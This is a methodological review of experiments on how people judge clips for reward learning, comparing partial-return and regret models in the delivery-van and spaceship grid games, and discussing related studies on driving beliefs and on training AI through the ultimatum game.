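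Knox and colleagues tested this by holding the difference in partial return constant. They had enough varied data to do so at two values, where the first clip earned $1 or $2 less than the second. In both cases, people were more likely to choose the first clip if it did more to improve the van's position. The rank correlation between this improvement and people's answers was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001), where 0 means two orderings are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly.

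This result is the study's clearest evidence against the partial return model. It does not depend on the logistic rule or on a choice of β, and a correlation of 0.3 is too large to dismiss. It is weaker evidence for regret, because a judge who liked to see the van end up near its destination could produce a similar correlation without knowing the value of any square.

### How well do the models predict answers?

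Knox and colleagues also calculated each model's cross-entropy loss, averaged over the answers (lower is better). They used the true rewards and fitted only their scale, which is in effect β. To avoid testing a model on the answers used to fit it, they divided the answers into ten parts and tested the model on each part after fitting the scale on the other nine.

The third column of the table converts each loss into a typical probability, e^(−loss), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the recorded answers.

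| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing** | 0.693 | 50% |
| **Partial return** | 0.620 | 54% |
| **Regret** | 0.573 | 56% |
| **Three fitted weights** | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts them well. The difference between the two models is small for a single answer but adds up over many. The average participant gave 36 answers, and a set of 36 answers with average losses would be about five times as probable under the regret model as under the partial return model.

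The last row is for the more general score, which gives separate weights to the value of the starting square, the partial return and the value of the final square. The best weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32, respectively. These are closer to the pattern for regret (−1, 1, 1) than to the one for partial return (0, 1, 0), but the starting square counts only about half as much as regret requires. People seem to have cared nearly as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned, and to have only partly allowed for where it began.

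This departure from regret is not trivial, since fitting the weights lowers the loss by a further 0.025, about half the improvement from partial return to regret. The best description of these participants therefore lies between the regret model and a model in which people ignore the start, such as Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return with accurate beliefs.

The weights also show how noisy the answers were. If two clips differed only in partial return, the fitted model would predict that 58 per cent of people choose the better one when the difference is $1, and 97 per cent when it is $10. In the coin example, it would predict that about 65 per cent choose clip A. The regret model also favours clip A, but this majority is much smaller than 88 per cent.

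### Why the loss is so high

Some of the loss comes from the way the researchers recorded ties. If a person answered "same", they counted half a vote for each clip, so the loss for that answer was

−½ ln(p) − ½ ln(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of choosing the first clip. This is lowest when p = 0.5, and even then it is 0.693. A model that correctly foresees a tie therefore scores no better than a guess. If the model had given one clip an 88 per cent chance, a "same" answer would cost it 1.13.

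Ties can explain the high loss only if they were very common. Even if a fifth of the answers had been "same", the regret model's average loss on the others would have been at most 0.54, which corresponds to a typical probability of 58 per cent instead of 56.

Inconsistency among the judges could explain much more. Imagine that people split 74 to 26 on every pair, and that a model predicts this exactly. Its average loss would be

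−0.74 × ln(0.74) − 0.26 × ln(0.26) = 0.573

which is the regret model's score. A loss of 0.573 might therefore come from an excellent model of inconsistent people or a mediocre model of consistent ones. To find out which, we would need to know how often people give the same answer to the same question. The delivery study has only about one and a half judgements per pair, which is too few to measure this well.

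Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random one time in ten. Knox and colleagues added a fixed chance of a random answer to each of their models and were surprised that the losses stayed the same to three decimal places. One possible reason is that they had already excluded anyone who chose a collision even once, and these people may have been the most likely to answer at random.

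### What an algorithm learned from the answers

The third comparison concerns the driving that results from the judgements. Knox and colleagues gave a learning algorithm the judgements but not the true rewards, which it estimated under one preference model or the other. They then calculated the best way to drive according to these estimates and scored it by the true rewards, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. They called any score above 0.9 near-optimal.

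Both models led to near-optimal driving with all 1,812 judgements, and also when the researchers divided the judgements into ten or fewer sets, each with at least 181. With smaller sets, of about 18 to 91 judgements, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant for sets of 36 (p = 0.003) and 91 (p = 0.007), but not for sets of 18 (p = 0.076).

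Knox and colleagues also tried the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same scoring rules. The two models did about equally well at several dataset sizes, including the largest. They differed most clearly with sets of about 91 and 362 judgements, where the partial return model failed to produce near-optimal driving about twice as often as the other model.

Without a second batch of pairs, these results would have favoured regret far more strongly. From the 1,437 judgements in the first batch alone, the algorithm that assumed partial return learned to drive much worse than at random, scoring −12.7, while the one that assumed regret scored 0.999. The researchers then collected the second batch to help the partial return model. It included clips in which the episode ended early. Without such clips, an algorithm that assumes partial return cannot determine whether an ordinary step is good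 or bad.

The regret model did better on the full dataset even though that dataset included pairs chosen to help the partial return model, which makes the result more convincing. But a developer who assumes partial return and collects clips in the usual way may not think to include such pairs, and could get a result closer to the first than the second.

Good driving is also poor evidence about how people judge. In simulations on 100 random maps, Knox and colleagues trained each model on answers generated by that same model, so each described its judge perfectly. After 30 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving on 83 maps and the partial return model on 73. The regret model can evidently learn more from a small dataset even when both models are correct. It might therefore have produced better driving from human answers even if it described people no better than the partial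 return model. The correlations and losses are better evidence about people, though the driving results help a developer choose a model.

### Selected judges

The final dataset included 50 people, about a third of those who took part. Some exclusions were reasonable, because the test is only meaningful for people who have learned the rewards. But the exclusions may also have affected which model performed best.

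Two of the seven survey questions asked whether it could ever be a good choice to hit a roadblock or enter the brick area. The correct answer to both was "yes, in certain circumstances", because a small loss now can shorten the route. A participant who judged only by immediate gains and losses might well have answered no. Participants could get both questions wrong and still pass, since the threshold was 4.5 points out of 7, but those who already thought as the regret model describes had an advantage.

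The rule about sheep does not directly favour either model, because a collision has both a low partial return and a high regret. But it removes people for a single mistake. Suppose a careful person chooses the wrong clip 5 per cent of the time and sees ten pairs in which only one van hits a sheep. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. Among the 85 people who passed the survey, 41 per cent broke the rule. Many of the excluded participants may therefore have understood the game, and excluding them makes the remaining participants look more reliable than people usually are.

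Developers who collect feedback also screen their judges, so a selected sample is somewhat realistic. But the study supports a claim about people who understand a task well, and the regret model is most doubtful for people who do not. Knox and colleagues collected no demographic information, so we cannot tell how else these participants differed from the general public.

### Fifty people or 1,812 judgements?

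The tests are less certain than they appear because each participant answered many questions. If someone wrongly believed that coins disappear after the van collects them, the same mistake would affect every pair with a coin. That person's answers would then resemble each other more than they resembled anyone else's, so 36 answers from one person would provide less information than one answer from each of 36 people.

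Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how closely one person's answers resemble each other. With m = 36, a ρ of only 0.05 would reduce 1,812 judgements to the equivalent of about 660 independent ones. A ρ of 0.1 would reduce them to about 400. The true value for these data could be higher or lower, and it could differ from one comparison to another.

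An ordinary p-value for a correlation assumes that the judgements are independent, so the p < 0.0001 probably overstates the certainty. Knox and colleagues give the losses without a margin of error. One remedy would be to calculate, for each of the 50 people, how much better regret predicted their answers than partial return did, and then test whether the average difference is above zero. Other researchers could do this if the public dataset shows which answers came from the same person.

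### What the participants had learned

The quality of a taught-reward experiment depends on its teaching, which should convey the rewards without suggesting how to compare clips. There is some reason to doubt that the teaching did this here.

In a later paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a control group whose data seem to be largely the same. It has 42 people in one batch and 8 in another, who made 1,793 judgements in total, and the paper reports the same mistake with the consent form. They write that they taught this group by the same procedure as in the delivery study. During practice, everyone in that experiment saw a figure for regret, labelled "opportunity cost", which the instructions explained as the least money lost by taking one's own route instead of the best one.

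If the original participants saw it too, the study had introduced them to the quantity later found in their answers. The figure could have made them more likely to think of the best route, even though it did not appear while they compared clips and nobody told them to use it. The question this control group answered, "Which shows better behavior?", may also have encouraged people to judge the driver's decisions rather than the results.

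Later control groups make this explanation less likely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran two more experiments on the same map. During practice, the control participants saw only their partial return, shown as the "score so far". They then answered a more neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?". If practice had determined people's judgements, these groups should have leaned towards partial return. The researchers report that people in their control conditions naturally tended to follow regret.

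More fundamentally, these experiments can reveal a knowledge gap or a question gap but not a value gap, because the experimenters decide what the right values are. In the delivery study, participants had no stake in the van's profits and were told exactly what each event was worth. The study therefore shows how people make comparisons using values they have been given. A person who judges a home robot or a medical assistant is given no such values, and may never have decided how much delay would be worth accepting to avoid a small risk.

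### Follow-ups and other domains

The later control groups are also the closest thing to a replication, although the team overlaps with the original one. The researchers excluded 9 of 19 control participants in the first experiment and 11 of 20 in the second, which left small groups of 10 and 9. With so many exclusions, these groups do little to reduce the concern about selection.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. The reward is +50 for reaching Earth, −100 for the worst square, −5 for an ordinary square and −15 for an asteroid field. A gold nugget adds 3 and space junk subtracts 1. The penalty for moving is therefore much larger than in the delivery game, and collecting a gold nugget never fully offsets it. Ten control participants learned the rules of both games and judged clips from the new one.

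Their answers fitted the regret model well, and more closely than another group's answers fitted partial return, even though that group had been trained to judge by partial return. This is the best sign so far that the original finding does not depend on one map or one set of rewards. However, both games are small grids in which people can see the whole map and the destination at once, which makes it much easier to look beyond the end of a clip than it would be in a video of a robot or the middle of a conversation.

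The first study found that people give the start of a clip about half the weight that regret requires. The follow-ups could not test this finding, because both clips in each pair on the delivery map started from the same square. The first study is therefore still the only evidence for it.

Other researchers have proposed models that the delivery game could not test. In 2023, Kim and colleagues published a model in which the reward for a step can depend on what happened earlier in the clip, and some steps count for more than others. For example, a judge might give a robot less credit for picking up a cup if it had just dropped it. In the delivery game, the reward for each move depends only on the van's square and where it goes next, so a judge who follows the scoring rules has no reason to consider earlier moves. A taught-reward experiment could include a rule that depends on earlier moves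 and test whether people apply it.

*SP3O* (2026) argues that the regret model requires judges to know too much. Its own model, which lies between partial return and regret, assumes only that people understand how the environment responds to the policy they are watching. For example, a judge who sees a van going in circles might expect it to keep circling, without knowing the best route from there. This is plausible, and people could form such expectations just by watching clips. But Knox and colleagues drew their clips from all possible sequences of moves, so participants had no consistent driver to learn about. Dandekar and colleagues have shown that human judges' beliefs about an agent's abilities can change their answers, which is another reason to vary the driver.

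Some researchers have begun to treat the delivery result as established. In their follow-up on mistaking advantage for reward, Knox and colleagues assume that regret is the better model of true human preferences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human answers instead of collecting them, and cites the delivery study to justify its way of doing so. It avoids labelling short clips by partial return, on the grounds that such labels do not match human judgements, and compares whole episodes by their total reward. The whole-episode comparison is the more cautious choice, but simulated judges cannot provide new evidence about people. Such work therefore adds to the influence of the original 50 participants without testing whether they were typical.

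### A stronger test

The most obvious improvement would be to add chance, because no experiment can distinguish regret from the change in expected return without it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have built a version with tunnels, where a van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random. They used it mainly to study the wording of the question, with ten people in each group, but it could also be used to distinguish the two models.

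Suppose a van is on white road, four steps from its destination and next to a tunnel it can use only once. Entering the tunnel carries no penalty, and the van comes out either two or ten steps from the destination, with equal probability. The best total from the starting square is 47. The tunnel is worth (49 + 41)/2 = 45 on average, so entering it is a mistake with a regret of 2. One clip shows the van taking an ordinary step forward, and the other shows it entering the tunnel and coming out at the nearer exit, which raises its expected total from 47 to 49.

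With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 88 per cent of people will prefer the step forward. The model based on the change in expected return predicts that 88 per cent will prefer the lucky trip through the tunnel. A person who dislikes gambling would also choose the step, so the experiment should include pairs in which a sensible gamble turns out badly. The regret model predicts that people will choose the gamble in those pairs.

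The experiment should also include pairs on which the regret model looks likely to fail. For example, one van starts three steps from the destination and arrives, while another starts four steps away, drives just as well, and stops one step short. Both have zero regret, so the model predicts an even split, but most people may well favour the van that arrived. Other pairs could separate the value of a square from its distance to the destination by ending one clip close to the destination but behind a row of houses. If people still favour that clip, they are probably judging by how close the van looks to the destination.

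To interpret such an answer, researchers would need to know whether the participant could find the best route. They could record the routes each person takes when asked to drive from the squares where the clips end. Someone who drives around the houses without hesitation but still prefers the clip that ends behind them has a question gap, while someone who gets stuck there has a knowledge gap. Researchers could also use the routes to compare optimal values directly with the returns each person would actually achieve. Since driving can teach people about the map, half the participants should do it before the comparisons and half afterwards.

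Some pairs should appear twice, well apart and with the clips on opposite sides, to show how low the loss could go. If a person chooses a particular clip with the same probability p each time, the two answers will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 62 per cent would imply that p is about 0.75 and that even a perfect model would have a loss of about 0.57. The regret model's score in the delivery study would then be close to the best possible. Agreement of 80 per cent would imply that p is about 0.89 and that a perfect model could reach 0.35, so the same score would leave much room for improvement. The calculation slightly overstates the judges' consistency, because some people will remember their first answer.

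Researchers should then test the models on people and maps that were not used to fit them. If they use the same person's answers to fit and test a model, its success may reflect that person's habits. This matters little when they fit a single scale, but much more when a model has separate weights or beliefs for each judge. Researchers should also publish the predictions before they collect the answers, so that nobody can adjust a model to suit the results.

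Finally, the experiment needs enough judgements of each pair. Suppose one model predicts an even split and another predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose the first clip. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that exists. The approximate number of independent judgements is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

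where p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.73. The result is 34.6, so the pair needs about 35 judgements from 35 different people. If the second model predicted only 60 per cent, the pair would need about 194.

Large differences between clips are therefore worth looking for. With β = 1, a lead of $1 produces a 73 per cent majority. The participants in the delivery study were noisier, and according to the weights fitted to their answers, the same majority would require a lead of about $3 in partial return.

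The same 35 people can judge many pairs, as long as the researchers treat each person, rather than each answer, as one observation when they draw conclusions across pairs. If researchers excluded people at the delivery study's rate, they would have to recruit about 100 to keep 35. They would do better to analyse everybody's answers first and then report whether the result changes when they leave out those who failed the survey or preferred a collision.

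## Experiments that change how people judge

The people in the delivery study leaned towards regret although nobody told them to. A different screen, set of instructions or question might have changed that. To test this, researchers divide people at random into groups, teach every group the same rewards, vary something else between the groups, and compare the answers. Any difference beyond chance should then come from what they varied.

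Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind. In each, they tried to move two groups towards different preference models and compared them with a control group. The table shows how often people's answers matched the choice the target model predicts when there is no random error.

| Experiment | People per group | Target model | Match in control group | Match in target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
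| **Display** | 39 to 43 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| **Training** | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| **Training, then a new game** | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| **Wording** | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| **Wording, with chance** | 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
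| | | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

### Showing people the numbers

The display experiment used the delivery map. While comparing clips, 39 people saw the partial return of each clip, labelled "score", and 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". A control group of 42 saw only the clips. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the figures, but answers moved towards whichever quantity was on the screen, and both effects were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

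The comparison is flawed because the groups judged different mixes of pairs. A second batch of participants judged pairs in which one clip ended early, often because the van had reached its destination. Many of these pairs are easy, since almost any way of judging favours a van that arrives. They make up 46 per cent of the partial return group's data and 41 per cent of the regret group's, but only 21 per cent of the control group's. The target groups might therefore have matched their models more often even if the display had no effect.

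The partial return group's larger share of second-batch pairs can explain only part of its closer match to the partial return model. At the extreme, if every answer about a second-batch pair matched the model, the control group's overall match of 48.6 per cent would imply a match of 35 per cent on the other pairs. People who judged in exactly the same way, but had the partial return group's share of second-batch pairs, would then have matched the model 65 per cent of the time, compared with the actual 75.3 per cent. For regret, the same calculation gives 67 per cent, compared with an actual 75.8. The display therefore did affect people's judgements, though the table probably exaggerates the size of the effect.

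The mix of pairs matters more for what an algorithm learned. In almost every comparison, rewards learned from the display groups led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group. But an algorithm that assumes partial return needs pairs in which one clip ends early, and these made up more than twice as large a share of the partial return group's data. The pairs may have contributed as much to the better driving as the judgements did. The researchers also lost their records of the people they excluded, so nobody can check whether exclusion rates differed between groups.

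A developer could not use this display in practice, because calculating the figures requires already knowing the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept. It shows how readily judges use a number they are shown.

### Training people to follow a rule

Developers could train judges without knowing the rewards in advance, if the judges can practise on another task. In the second experiment, people learned to calculate either the partial return (labelled the "score so far" in the course) or the partial return plus the value of the final square (labelled the "biggest possible final score"). Both clips in a pair started from the same square, so the second total ranks them exactly as regret does.

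Participants calculated their total for several clips and compared six pairs without guidance. They then learned the rule for choosing, followed a worked example, and compared twelve more pairs with feedback. They were also warned against the rival rule. The partial return group, for example, learned not to choose a van merely because it might earn more later.

Ten people in each group then judged 50 pairs each, and all three groups covered the same 500 pairs. Both kinds of training increased the match with the target model (p < 0.01). However, the groups also answered different questions. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the trained groups had to say which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score. Those are arithmetic questions with right answers, so the experiment tests whether people can do the arithmetic at least as much as whether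 training changes how they form preferences.

About a quarter of the trained groups' answers still did not match the rule. Some of the mismatches may be ties, but people seem to make many mistakes when they compare three-step clips, even after practice and with a plain question.

Exclusions weaken the comparison further. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 9 of the 19 people trained on partial return, about the same share as in the control group, but only 1 of the 11 trained on regret. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if later exclusions are unrelated to the training. Here they may well be related, because the survey used to screen participants favoured anyone who had just learned to look ahead. The study therefore compared nearly everyone trained on regret with only the half or so of those trained on partial return who passed the survey.

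The significance tests also treat each answer as independent, although only ten people produced each set. If one person's answers are as similar to each other as in the milder case considered for the delivery study (ρ = 0.05), each set of roughly 500 answers provides about as much information as 145 independent answers. By a rough calculation that ignores the matching of pairs, the effect of partial return training would still be clear (p < 0.001), but the effect of regret training would not (p ≈ 0.2). The regret effect was harder to detect because the control group was already much closer to regret than to partial return.

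### Good pupils, bad lessons

The algorithm that assumed regret learned to drive better from the answers of people trained on regret. People trained on partial return followed their rule just as closely, yet the algorithm that assumed partial return did comparatively badly with their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their own partial-return result is an exception.

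They attribute the failure to how the clips were chosen. In the display experiment, they had picked pairs by hand to suit the partial return model. In the training experiment, they mostly drew actions at random, to imitate ordinary practice. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early, which they say was too few for the partial return model, however well the judges answered.

To check this explanation, they added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination and the other was still driving, and had software label them using the true rewards. The partial return algorithm then produced near-optimal driving more often with every group's data. This supports the explanation, though the test favoured it because the added labels contained no human error.

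The partial return algorithm did surprisingly well with answers from the people trained on regret. The researchers suggest that it learned the optimal advantage and treated it as a reward, a mistake that Knox and colleagues had shown to be largely harmless. If so, the algorithm did better with judges who departed from its assumption about how people judge than with those who followed it. A developer who measures only how well judges conform to a model could easily miss this.

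### Taking the rule to a new game

Training would be most useful if people could learn a rule in a simple game and then apply it to a task whose rewards nobody has written down. The third experiment tested whether the rule would transfer to a different game. Participants took the same course on the delivery map, then learned the spaceship game and judged clips from it. The researchers still taught them the new game's rewards, so the experiment did not test whether the rule helps people express their own values.

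The partial return rule transferred, but the regret rule appeared not to, since the group trained on it matched the regret model no more often than the control group did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, against 1.2 in the partial return group. They also rated their ability to work out the quantity at 4.6 out of 7, against 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant, and neither had appeared in the earlier training experiment.

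A focus rating of 2.4 is still towards the easy end, so the second answer may be more informative. People seem to have found the calculation hard, whether or not they were tired. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the training made no difference mainly because untrained people already matched the model 72.9 per cent of the time. The group trained on regret dropped only slightly, from 75.4 per cent in the delivery game to 72.6 per cent in the new one. The researchers also mention this lack of room for improvement, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since control groups seem to do something like that without effort.

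Untrained people fitted regret in this game better than trained people fitted partial return, as reported earlier, but only when fit is measured by cross-entropy loss. The share of matching answers was lower for the untrained group, at 73 per cent against 86 per cent for the trained one. How strongly people lean towards regret in the new game therefore depends on the measure.

Rewards learned from each of the two trained groups led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group. This is puzzling for the group trained on regret, because the training had not made their answers conform to regret any better. The researchers compared the driving results by inspecting curves, without a significance test, and with ten people per group the improvement may be due to chance.

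### Changing only the question

Rewording a question costs almost nothing. In the fourth experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave all three groups the same introduction to the delivery game and varied only what they asked:

- control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes increased the agreement between people's answers and partial return from 54.8 to 65.2 per cent. Asking about decisions made no detectable difference (p = 0.71). Whatever the wording, people's answers tracked how much each clip improved the van's position.

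The first of these effects is fragile. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants and stopped at nine per group because they could not find a tenth person who passed the survey in time. They report p = 0.016 for the difference in matching rates. If we again allow for some correlation between answers from the same person, p rises to about 0.09.

The wording may have been too weak. The researchers voted on a shortlist of questions they had proposed, and one of the rejected questions asked which path would be better "if the task ended after the path". That is closer to the definition of partial return because it rules out any later reward, whereas people asked about "immediate outcomes" have to decide how soon is immediate.

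The last experiment added tunnels, so that good decisions could turn out badly. One group again had to say which path reflected better decision-making. Another group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people think about both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up. Neither question significantly moved answers towards the model it targeted. The second question significantly improved the fit to the regret model, which was not its target.

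This accident affects how we read the other experiments. The interventions may merely have taught people the rewards more thoroughly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that a group that understood the rewards better should fit every model better, whereas each of their groups was the best fit only for its target model. This is true of the display experiment and the first training experiment. But in the tunnel experiment, the group asked which path they would start with was the best fit for both models. By the researchers' own reasoning, these ten people may just have understood the game better or answered more consistently.

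The tunnel task could also have shown whether untrained people judge decisions or results, which the delivery study could not. The control group's judgements matched the change in expected return 67.8 per cent of the time and regret 65.9 per cent. With ten people, a difference of about two percentage points is too small to answer the question.

### Doubts about the driver

In the belief-based model, people judge an action partly by what they think the agent can do. Dandekar and colleagues tested this by changing people's opinion of a self-driving car. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The third group watched no introductory video.

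Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route for the same length of time, but one drive was faster and left less room for error. In one pair, the car waited behind a slow vehicle on a single-lane road in one clip and successfully overtook it in the other. Participants reported which clip they preferred and why, and how confident they were.

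People who had watched the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had watched competent driving (p = 0.015, corrected for multiple comparisons). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means that a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the competent-driving group about 66 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.23 for the crash and 0.85 for competent driving). Most of the difference between the two video groups seems to have come from the crash, though the study was too small to be sure.

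These results depend on heavy filtering. To stay in the data, participants had to strongly prefer the good driving in two test pairs, one with a crash into a guardrail and one with a red light, and say they were extremely confident. This left 146 people, or 56 per cent. The rule excluded careless participants, but also attentive ones who avoid the top of a rating scale. Dandekar and colleagues then randomly dropped four people from each of two groups to leave 46 in each, although their tests do not need equal-sized groups.

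Dandekar and colleagues also applied a more troubling filter, averaging only the answers that each person gave with extremely high confidence. Suppose somebody prefers the cautious drive in eight of 15 pairs and the fast one in the other seven, all with extremely high confidence. The cautious share is 53 per cent. If a crash video shakes this person's confidence in four of the fast choices, the analysis keeps eight cautious answers and three fast ones, and the share rises to 73 per cent even though no preference has changed. An analysis of all 15 answers would show how much of the effect came from this filter, but the researchers do not report one.

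It is also unclear whether the videos changed only people's opinion of the car. Participants who had watched a video described the skills the car needed to learn, and a language model, GPT-4, rated their comments. The comments were more critical after the crash video, so it probably lowered people's opinion of the car. But a crash can also make people think about danger in general, and they might then favour caution from any driver, including an excellent one. Of the participants who said they would not ride in a self-driving car, the largest group had watched the crash, which fits either explanation.

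If judges' beliefs about the car are the cause, developers can influence them to some extent. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that developers tell judges about a system's known limits, or collect answers in rounds and show judges the system's latest behaviour before each round. In their simulations, though, judges with accurate beliefs did not always produce the best agent.

### Answers meant as lessons

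A person who shapes a learner has a reason to answer strategically, an idea that predates the current methods. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) argued that people's praise and criticism depend on how well the learner currently performs. A dog that sits after three commands may deserve praise in its first week of training but none in its second year. An algorithm that treats praise as a fixed score for sitting will wrongly conclude that sitting has become less valuable.

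Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool used the ultimatum game to study people who knew they were training an AI. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything, so turning down $2 costs the responder $2.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool told some participants, but not others, that their choices would train an AI. As the title indicates, people gave up money to teach the AI to be fair. Their 2024 paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended this to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account by their university, WashU. That is more people than Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues analysed in any of their experiments, and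 the choices involved real money.

People again changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit from the training themselves. Those who had trained the AI still behaved differently when they came back and learned that their choices would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit.

The researchers did not ask people why they acted this way, so the motive remains uncertain. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) distinguishes between two possible explanations, a quick response to social norms and a deliberate attempt to gain something. The difference matters for preference learning because a norm might hold across many tasks, but a calculated answer will change with the person's theory of how the algorithm learns, and most people have little idea how it learns.

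Whether ordinary choices or teaching choices are better evidence of people's preferences depends on what a developer wants to know. Someone may accept $2 from a stranger because they need the money, but refuse the same offer when teaching an AI because they think it unfair. The refusal is better evidence of what this person wants from an AI that proposes splits, while the acceptance is more useful for predicting which offers people accept. An algorithm that confuses the two kinds of choice can draw false conclusions, for example by inferring from the refusal that the person would rather have nothing than $2.

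### Clearer answers or different ones?

In all these experiments, people's answers change while the rewards or the options stay the same. One encouraging reading is that a person with perfectly stable values can judge either the outcome or the decision, so an instruction that says which one to judge may simply close a question gap. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues interpret their work this way and suggest that developers might collect both kinds of judgement. An algorithm can learn from judgements of outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from judgements of decisions that the ticket was a bad buy.

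The other reading is that these experiments measure the effect of the interface. Judges follow whichever measure they are shown, whether a score or an opportunity cost. If their judgements depend so heavily on what is on the screen, an algorithm trained on them may learn what the designer chose to emphasise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discuss this reading, citing work by D'Alonzo and colleagues that treats collecting preferences as a kind of survey design. They accept that feedback reflects both people's preferences and the way researchers ask for them.

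Follow-up questions provide some evidence on the dispute. After the first training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. In the spaceship experiment, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. People trained on partial return answered clearly and consistently, but they were following a rule that they often thought was wrong.

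This need not be a problem if the algorithm models which question people were answering. An accountant can report a company's cash balance accurately while thinking that profit matters more. But the rule people learn may leave out something the developer needs. For example, a judge who has learned to ignore everything after a clip ends will not mark a robot down for leaving the gas on unless the clip also shows the resulting fire.

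A more basic problem with the encouraging reading is that participants in the delivery and spaceship games had no views of their own about sheep and coins for the training to disturb. These experiments are therefore almost no evidence that people's own values would survive the same training. The driving and ultimatum studies do involve values that people already held, but nobody knows the right answer in those studies.

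### Testing whether the value has changed

To tell whether altered questions help people express their values more clearly or change those values, researchers need evidence beyond the answers to those questions. One simple test would be to show people false figures. In the coin example from the delivery map, the van that heads for its destination has a regret of 0, and the van that goes back and forth over the coin has a regret of 2. Researchers could swap these figures on the screen. People who use the display to help them apply the rewards they have learned should sometimes notice the error, while people who simply defer to the display will choose the van on the coin.

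For values that people already hold, researchers could ask about the same trade-off in two ways. Suppose a household robot can clear a table quickly, at some risk of breaking a plate, or slowly and safely. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, then train one to judge immediate outcomes and the other to judge decisions. An algorithm uses the matching preference model to estimate, from each group's answers, how many minutes of delay people would accept to save a plate. If both estimates are near ten minutes, the training probably changed only the form of people's answers. If one is ten and the other is thirty, either the training changed what people value or at least one of the models is wrong.

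A third group without training could help to separate those explanations. It could also help to have people make a choice that resembles neither lesson, such as setting the robot's speed for their own home, before the training and again a week later. People who have only learned a new way to answer should choose about the same speed both times. A lasting change would look more like the habit that Treiman and colleagues found, although that habit could be a learned way of responding rather than a new view about fairness.

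The driving study needs a different check, because beliefs and values can both make people cautious. Researchers could tell participants that the car completes this manoeuvre safely 999 times in 1,000. If participants believe this, the earlier video should no longer affect what they think the car can do. Any remaining difference between the groups would suggest that watching the crash changed how much risk people were willing to accept. Researchers should also ask participants to estimate the odds, since some who watched the crash will not believe the figure.

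All of these tests assume that people had a value to begin with. Suppose the two groups with the household robot settle on ten and thirty minutes, give the same answers a month later, and each insist that their figure is right. If they had never thought about broken plates before the study, the training helped to create their value rather than distorting an existing one, and the developer who chose the training also helped to choose the answer.

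## Evidence from feedback used to train language models

In the delivery game, the researchers knew exactly what each event was worth. Feedback for language models is far more plentiful, but it comes without known values. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 40 million comparisons, most of them labelled by software rather than people. In a typical comparison, a judge reads a question and two replies and picks the better one.

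Researchers can check whether judges agree with one another, whether they give the same answer when asked again, and whether they answer correctly when a question has a right answer. Researchers can learn a good deal from these checks about how well judgements track correctness, but very little about which preference model people follow.

### Why single replies rarely separate the models

Suppose two replies to a question are worth 5 and 3 to the judge, the best possible reply would be worth 6, and the conversation ends after the reply. The partial return model uses the difference between the two values, which is 2. The regret model uses how far each reply falls short of the best one, and these regrets, 1 and 3, also differ by 2. With β = 1, both models therefore predict that 88 per cent of people will choose the first reply. The value of the best reply cancels because both replies answer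 the same question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most feedback for language models concerns single steps like this, which is also why Knox and colleagues could derive the usual training method from either model.

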